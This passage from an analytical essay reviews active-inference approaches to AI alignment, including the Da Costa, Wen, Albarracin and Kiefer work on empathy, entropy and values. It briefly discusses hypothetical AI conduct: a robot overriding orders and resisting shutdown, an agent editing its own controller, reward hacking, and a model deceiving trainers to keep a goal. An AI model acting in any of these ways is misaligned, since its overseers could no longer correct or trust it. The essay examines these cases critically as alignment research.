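Later papers by other researchers have tried to get from shared facts to human preferences. Da Costa and colleagues, including Friston, propose that an AI should infer another agent's model, including its preferences, from its behaviour, and then act to fulfil those preferences. The AI would not need to start with the same model as the person it serves.

Da Costa and colleagues define harm to an agent as its surprise under its own model, and well-being as the negative of harm. To illustrate, they sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. The robot's only preferences concern how much harm a person suffers, with low harm exponentially more probable than high harm. Because it scores plans by ambiguity as well as risk, as usual, it also has a reason to ask how the person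 is. They expect such a robot to learn Asimov's other two laws, obedience and self-preservation, because disobedience surprises people and the robot must continue to exist to help them.

They ran no experiment and call the proposal "necessarily conceptual". It requires agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own, "a capability that remains to be developed". They also warn that an agent can use empathy to manipulate people. Even a benevolent robot would do what it thought best for people when they explicitly ordered otherwise, so they suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough. If a robot that overrode orders in this way also sought to preserve itself and was sure of its own usefulness, it could have a reason to resist being switched off.

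Another problem with equating harm with surprise is that someone who has learned to expect very little, and gets it, is rarely surprised. Da Costa and colleagues could reply that the person's model also contains their preferences, so a bad life would still count as surprising. But Byrnes pointed out that people's expectations and wishes often differ. An AI that inferred both from behaviour might conclude that someone resigned to a bad life is content with it.

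In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Bo Wen of IBM proposes that people state their preferences in words. Agents form a hierarchy in which preferences pass from higher agents to lower ones, with human values at the outermost layer. To check its reasoning, an agent calculates its free energy in two mathematically equivalent ways, has a language model describe each result and repeats the process until the descriptions agree. Wen argues that instruction is more direct than reward, noting that monkeys need a year of conditioning to learn a card-sorting task that people grasp after a brief explanation.

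Wen reports no results and proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles. These puzzles could test how well the agents reason, but would hardly test whether human values are preserved as they pass down the hierarchy. What an agent writes may also differ from what drives its choices, and agreement between two descriptions from the same language model is weak evidence that either is correct.

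### Prediction and concern in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Mahault Albarracin and colleagues tested whether agents that predict each other cooperate. Albarracin also co-wrote the white paper. The study first appeared in February 2026, and the results below come from the August revision.

The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent scores each action by

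G = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other)

where each G on the right is an expected payoff with its sign reversed. The empathy parameter λ runs from 0, for an agent that counts only its own payoff, to 1, for an agent that counts only its partner's. All the agents predict their partner's next move from past rounds. Some also learn about the partner's character, including the partner's own λ, and value information about it.

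The main comparison used 100-round games, with 25 runs for each pairing and agents that planned one round ahead.

| Pair | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents (λ = 0, no learning) | 0% | 100% |
| Two self-interested agents that learn (λ = 0) | 0% | 96% |
| Two empathic agents that learn (λ = 0.6) | 95% | 0% |

The first two kinds of agent model their partners as having the same structure as themselves, which is close to what the white paper recommends, yet they never settle into cooperation. Given the payoffs, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is 5λ − p − 1, where p is the probability that the partner cooperates. At λ = 0 this is negative for every p, so better prediction could not have led them to cooperate.

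The same formula explains why empathic agents are easy to exploit. At λ = 0.6, cooperating scores better than defecting even when the partner is certain to defect. Paired with a self-interested agent, the empathic one kept cooperating and earned about 5 points less per round than its partner. Against a partner that always defected, it cooperated even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

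When both agents had the same λ and learned about each other, mutual cooperation rose from 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3 to 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. Learning made less difference, raising mutual cooperation from 47% to 53% in a separate test where the agent's λ was 0.4 and its partner's was 0.7.

Foresight can matter much more. Against a tit-for-tat player, which copies its partner's last move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when planning one round ahead and 95% when planning two. With the same payoffs, even a purely selfish agent has reason to cooperate. If the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate, cooperating and then defecting earns 8 points over two rounds, while defecting twice earns 6. An agent that replanned every round would keep putting off the defection. But this works only because the tit-for-tat player can retaliate, and people may be unable to retaliate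 against a far more capable AI.

The experiment provides little evidence about active inference in particular, because the agents chose their moves using the game's payoffs rather than the prior preferences in their generative models. Albarracin and colleagues expect the same result from any design that separates predicting a partner from caring about the partner's outcomes.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ respond to how the partner behaves, which would protect empathic agents from exploitation. This could also lead an AI to stop caring about people who failed to cooperate with it. In their experiments, they gave each agent a fixed λ. They ask what separates such a parameter from genuine concern, a question they say their framework "can pose but not yet resolve".

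## Kiefer's argument that digital agents cannot hold values

Albarracin and colleagues left open what separates an empathy parameter from genuine concern. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, which he wrote alone and released before their study, Kiefer takes a position on which no parameter in a digital program could amount to concern. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs are constraints, which are easy to encode. Desires have to generate action from within.
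2. In living things, action comes from a tendency to maximise entropy under constraints.
3. This tendency can motivate an agent only if the agent's physical processes directly implement its thinking.
4. Digital computers work by suppressing the physical fluctuations this would require.

Kiefer concludes that agents simulated on digital computers have no motives of their own, even if their software minimises free energy, and therefore no values to align. There appears to be no published reply to the paper, but the biologist Michael Levin challenged parts of the argument after a recorded talk by Kiefer.

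### Beliefs and desires

A footprint, a book or a database can hold information as long as something can decode it. Kiefer therefore sets a low bar for states like knowing and remembering, and he readily credits AI systems with them. He treats beliefs as constraints, since learning that it has rained rules out some possibilities, but he thinks a desire has to produce movement from within. This fits his notion of an agent as something that originates change. For example, someone who pours a chemical cleaner down a pipe doesn't become a corrosive agent, because the cleaner does the corroding.

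But Kiefer grants that specific values are constraints too, a point he credits to Sander Van de Cruys. Wanting the room to be at 20 degrees narrows the possibilities just as much as believing that it is. He distinguishes the two by origin, since the world imposes beliefs on an organism, while the organism's values follow from how it is made. But a heater's set point also follows from how the heater is made, so this difference can't exclude software. His argument must therefore depend on what it means to generate action from within, which he explains in terms of entropy.

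### Entropy as a motive

In his *Entropy* paper, Kiefer compares three mathematical theories of what moves an agent when nobody rewards it. One is empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent's actions A have over its later observations O. It is the largest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

The first term rewards variety and the second rewards control. If an agent is in a room with four doors, each of which reliably leads somewhere different, its empowerment is ln 4, or about 1.39. If every door instead leads to one of the four places at random, the variety is the same but the agent can't control where it ends up, so its empowerment is zero.

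The maximum occupancy principle is more radical. It gives the agent no preferences at all, only a reward at each step for unpredictability:

α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)

The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts, and the agent adds up these rewards over the whole future, discounting later ones. Such agents still look for food and avoid danger because a dead agent has no more options, but Kiefer doubts that this behaviour follows from seeking variety alone. The simulations treat death as a state in which nothing further happens, so its entropy is zero. Real death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which raises entropy. He argues that death should therefore be "attractive" to a pure occupancy maximiser, unless the agent already has some sense of itself as distinct from its environment. He concludes that the theory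 contains a hidden constraint in favour of staying alive.

Active inference makes its constraints explicit. In one version, the agent chooses its probabilities over policies, Q(π), so as to minimise

E( G ) − H( Q(π) )

where G is the expected free energy of each policy. For the agent looking for its keys, G was 0 with the lamp on and 0.69 in the dark. Always choosing the lamp gives a total of 0, and tossing a coin gives −0.35. Choosing the lamp two times in three gives −0.41, the lowest possible value. The softmax rule is thus itself a case of maximising entropy under a constraint.

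*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review that cites Kiefer's paper, interprets active inference differently. It argues that the free energy principle has no term for the entropy of actions, and that an agent following it could end up content in a dark room with food and water. Kiefer admits that expected free energy alone doesn't supply this term, so the disagreement is largely about which version of the theory to use.

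A more basic objection is that entropy may not be a motive at all. Kiefer raises it himself in *Entropic motivation and the roots of agency*, the talk that Levin responded to. Being motivated normally means wanting something, and a system in complete equilibrium wants nothing and does nothing. He answers that much of life is free play, as when a cat that isn't hungry plays with its prey. He describes this as "more of an intuition so far than an argument".

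The comparison of the three theories shows that an agent can explore, play and look after itself without a task. But researchers showed this with simulations, such as one, described in the 2026 review, of a four-legged robot that spins and jumps under the maximum occupancy principle. Kiefer's argument about AI depends on the difference between entropy as a physical quantity and entropy as a number in a model, a difference his *Entropy* paper sets aside.

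### Why hardware matters to Kiefer

Kiefer compares living things to fire. Someone building a fire arranges the kindling, sticks and logs but doesn't make the energy, and once the fire catches, it spreads on its own. He describes living things as "higher-order fire", in which each process feeds others and the structures that sustain them can be inherited. A digital computer, in his view, is more like a sign made of flaming letters. People read the sign by its pattern of light and dark, which somebody imposed from outside. The flames' flickering adds nothing to the message, and light bulbs would work just as well.

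Kiefer thinks living things rely on mortal computation, in which the software can't outlive the hardware. In the strong form he adopts, variations in the physical medium "just are variations in belief". If an animal is unsure whether a predator is near, its uncertainty is the spread in the physical states of its neurons, not a number they encode. He developed this identity in his 2020 paper. Variational free energy and the free energy of physics are both an energy minus an entropy term, and Kiefer takes them to be the same quantity, apart from the units.

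A digital chip forces each transistor to represent a 0 or a 1 and ignores the variation in between. If that variation got through, the program would crash rather than become less certain. Kiefer argues that an uncertain agent can't be built from parts that are themselves certain. His mathematical point needs some care, because a fair coin is a mixture of two certainties, each with a weight of one half. His argument also needs the premise that a deterministic machine has no such weights, since it goes to exactly one next state at each step.

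Kiefer also cites evidence that larger agents form when smaller ones coordinate. In one study, the decisions of simple agents affected a higher-level agent only if those decisions were synchronised. In another, groups of developing embryos withstood disruption better than single embryos did. Neither study tests whether a digital system could do something equivalent, and Kiefer calls the general theory of how such agents emerge "arguably in its infancy".

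### Objections to the hardware thesis

Functionalists believe that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. Kiefer agrees with them about knowledge, which many materials can store, but not about life or finely graded beliefs. He argues that an agent's physical entropy determines how uncertain it is, a premise that a functionalist would reject.

Levin pressed the same point by asking whose uncertainty mattered. He said a deterministic system can be unable to predict itself, for example when a simple equation behaves chaotically or a program can't determine whether it will ever halt. Kiefer replied that a program would only be simulating an uncertain belief, and acknowledged that he was "reflexively" equating an agent's uncertainty with the uncertainty in a physical description of it. Most of the argument depends on equating the two, and neither the talk nor the August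 paper gives a functionalist much reason to do so.

Levin also described experiments with sorting algorithms a few lines long. When each number ran its own sorting procedure, numbers that used the same procedure tended to cluster, although the code had no instruction to cluster them. He called this a weird kind of intrinsic motivation, which is a debatable label. Kiefer said the work "really threw me for a loop", because the simple rules had produced unexpected behaviour without the kind of composition he thinks agents need.

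Most programs generate random numbers by a deterministic procedure, so anyone who knows the starting value can reproduce the sequence. Van de Cruys suggested replacing this procedure with a device that reads physical noise. Kiefer accepts that this would be "a first step" towards mortal computation, but says that living things depend on physical variability throughout the entire system. If the agent looking for its keys had such a device, it would still choose the lamp two times in three, and nobody could tell the difference from its behaviour. If the device is nevertheless a step towards having motives, then motives come in degrees, which is hard to reconcile with Kiefer's statement that the gap between digital and living representation "is infinite". In the talk he was more guarded, calling the difference very sharp even if, strictly speaking, it is continuous.

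Kiefer partly accepts the charge of vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special life force. He says it may be "rather accurate" to describe his view as appealing to a bioelectric version of Henri Bergson's *élan vital*, or vital impulse. But by this he means a tendency towards novelty through entropy production, found throughout the universe, and not a special substance. The electricity in a chip is therefore alive in his broad sense, but he denies that this small-scale life adds up to an agent at the scale of the chatbot a person talks to.

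Friston raised the problem that thermodynamics applies only above a certain size. Kiefer presumes that his argument would survive if thermodynamics merely summarised quantum events, though he thinks this "deserves further discussion". A related worry is that entropy depends on which large-scale description one chooses. Kiefer replies that inference has the same structure wherever one draws the line between what is known and what is left open. This reply helps against the charge that entropy is arbitrary, but a functionalist could use it to draw the line around the states of a program.

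Other researchers look for artificial values without thermodynamic hardware. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, agree with Kiefer that fitting the free energy principle isn't enough for an agent to have values, since a pair of swinging pendulums can fit it. In their view, an agent with its own values must keep itself going under conditions that could destroy it, and regulate its dealings with the world accordingly. Robots with a working metabolism have proved difficult to build, so the three researchers favour robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, much as habits do. *Artificial Id* (2026) goes further towards functionalism, reporting an adaptive drive that arose from the consequences of actions, although nobody gave the controller a task-specific objective. The paper makes only a narrow claim of agency and didn't test the drive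 together with a general-purpose reasoner. Still, both proposals offer ways of generating goals from within, and Kiefer's argument rules these out only if physical and mental uncertainty are identical.

### Controller hacking

Kiefer also looks to behaviour for a sign of the missing motives. An agent that games its reward does not change the machinery that reads the reward and turns it into action. He calls this machinery the controller, and changing it "controller hacking". A cleaning robot would be hacking its controller if it changed the rule "choose the plan with the highest score" to "choose the plan with the lowest score".

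Kiefer thinks a simulated agent could work out how to change its controller but would have no motive to. It would base any such decision on its present objective as its present controller interprets it, and the objective generally doesn't specify how a different controller should interpret it. The agent has no other standard by which to prefer the new controller.

This argument is convincing for pointless changes but not for useful ones. If a different planning method would lead to a cleaner room, the robot's current objective gives it a reason to adopt that method. Kiefer cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical work on programs that can rewrite all of their own code. He accepts that simulated agents often modify parts of their controllers. He claims only that there is a "base level" that an agent inside the simulation can't rationally change. But an AI system that can edit files and run code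 may be able to reach the program that runs it.

People, by contrast, revise their own drives. They change their habits, which can shift the set points their bodies maintain, and some meditate to change what they want and attend to. Kiefer cites an experiment that produced lasting changes in people's fear responses. He considers the objection that people do such things to satisfy desires they already have, such as a desire to feel calmer. He accepts that any specific goal can be described this way, but points out that free energy contains an entropy term as well as a preference term. He suggests that entropy maximisation is "the unique motivational principle" that can explain how living things go beyond their built-in drives.

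That claim is too strong, since useful self-modification has an ordinary explanation and a software agent can have the same entropy term in its objective. Kiefer also says that entropic motivation prevents short-sighted reward hacking "as a rule", but an example in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* suggests otherwise. A gambler who wanted only the greatest variety of actions and outcomes might stay at an enormous roulette table forever. If any agents are entropic, people are, and they do become addicted to gambling.

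### Openness as an ideal

Kiefer argues that living agents can revise their drives, and he treats this openness as the basis of morality. In his mathematical sketch, an agent's model has limited precision at its highest levels, so the agent is never completely certain about what will happen or what should happen. He links this to G. E. Moore's argument that a full description of the facts always leaves open whether something is good. Entropy measures how much a description leaves open, so Kiefer thinks it may capture the source of value. The analogy is loose, because a description of a coin before a toss also leaves open how it will land, even if nothing of value depends on the result.

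Kiefer finds the same ideal in several traditions. For Aristotle, a virtuous person has cultivated habits that keep any single passion from taking over. Kant held that moral action comes from a principle that could move any rational agent, not from an inclination. Zen Buddhism compares a mind free of attachments to a polished mirror. He interprets all three as descriptions of an agent in a local equilibrium, where passing feelings no longer decide what it does. Kant is the hardest to fit into this reading, because his moral law rules out certain actions, and maximising entropy doesn't by itself rule out any in particular.

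Kiefer sees one benefit of his argument for people who worry about AI, which is that genuine agents would be harder to scale up than digital systems. Developers can easily copy what a digital system has learned, but genuine agency would need hardware whose knowledge is harder to copy. He thinks thermodynamic computers, which use physical noise to represent uncertainty, could already achieve such agency on a small scale. Genuine agents might be self-interested, but teaching them values would at least make sense. He still wants people to create complex synthetic life "very cautiously, and only with extremely good reason".

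### Whether an entropic agent would protect people

Kiefer's account implies that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He accepts this and says it shows the account's limits, since agreement on particular goals also requires agents of comparable scale, and often a similar culture and history. Soldiers on opposite sides of a war are also deeply aligned in this sense. Deep alignment is necessary for sharing values but does not ensure safety.

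Entropy maximisation does give an agent one reason to leave people alone. In the earlier example of a person who might be in any of eight rooms, an agent that wanted variety would prefer to leave the doors unlocked, because its observations would then have an entropy of 2.08 instead of zero. But a person's death also raises entropy, as Kiefer argued against the maximum occupancy principle, so an agent that cared only about entropy would have no reason to prevent the death.

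In the talk, Levin said that he couldn't reconcile letting go of attachments with the view that people ought to fight things like childhood cancer. Kiefer agreed that it is bad for the innocent to suffer, but wasn't sure how to square this with his Kantian view that pursuing particular goals isn't the source of ultimate value. He also suggested that "the most benevolent agent is one that doesn't try to do anything". But to protect people, an agent must specifically value protecting them. Such values are constraints, and entropic motivation doesn't supply them.

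### Consequences for software agents

If Kiefer is right, the agents VERSES developed have no values, because they are programs that run on ordinary computers. Active inference gives them preferences and curiosity only as terms in their equations. The network that the white paper proposes could still pool beliefs, but its artificial members would have no goals of their own to share with people. Kiefer signed the white paper's more hopeful statement and doesn't explicitly withdraw it.

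Friston applied a different test in his interview with VERSES AI, saying that a large language model would have to issue the prompts itself to be an agent. A program could meet that condition on any hardware. *Artificial Id* notes that in current agents built on such models, external machinery still sets the objectives and controls when the agent continues or stops. Kulveit, in a paper he discussed with Filan, classes language models as "atypical active inference agents", also without addressing hardware.

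The most important part of Kiefer's conclusion for safety is his prediction that today's AI systems are unlikely to spontaneously become successful Machiavellian agents, because they lack lifelike motivation. In the talk he said that language models aren't coherent enough to have such intentions, though they could simulate them, and added that he "might be wrong".

Levin told Kiefer that people are bad at predicting the goals of new kinds of systems, and that he suspected language models might have motivations unrelated to what they say. Kiefer thinks a black box that merely acts like an agent poses a different kind of danger from a motivated agent. But a model that deceived its trainers to keep a bad goal would be dangerous whether or not it truly wanted anything. Kiefer expects reward hacking to increase as agents become more capable, so his argument gives little reassurance about what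 they will do.

Kiefer also holds that superficial alignment "cannot be trusted", because good behaviour in familiar situations may not carry over to others. He thinks the most serious immediate "existential risk" would come from trusting systems that only appear to be coherent agents.

The paper offers no experiment showing that good behaviour carries over less well in digital agents than in living ones. Developers could test a model in situations unlike those in its training, but if it behaved badly, the cause might be narrow training rather than a lack of real motives. People have real motives by Kiefer's account, yet some behave well only when watched.
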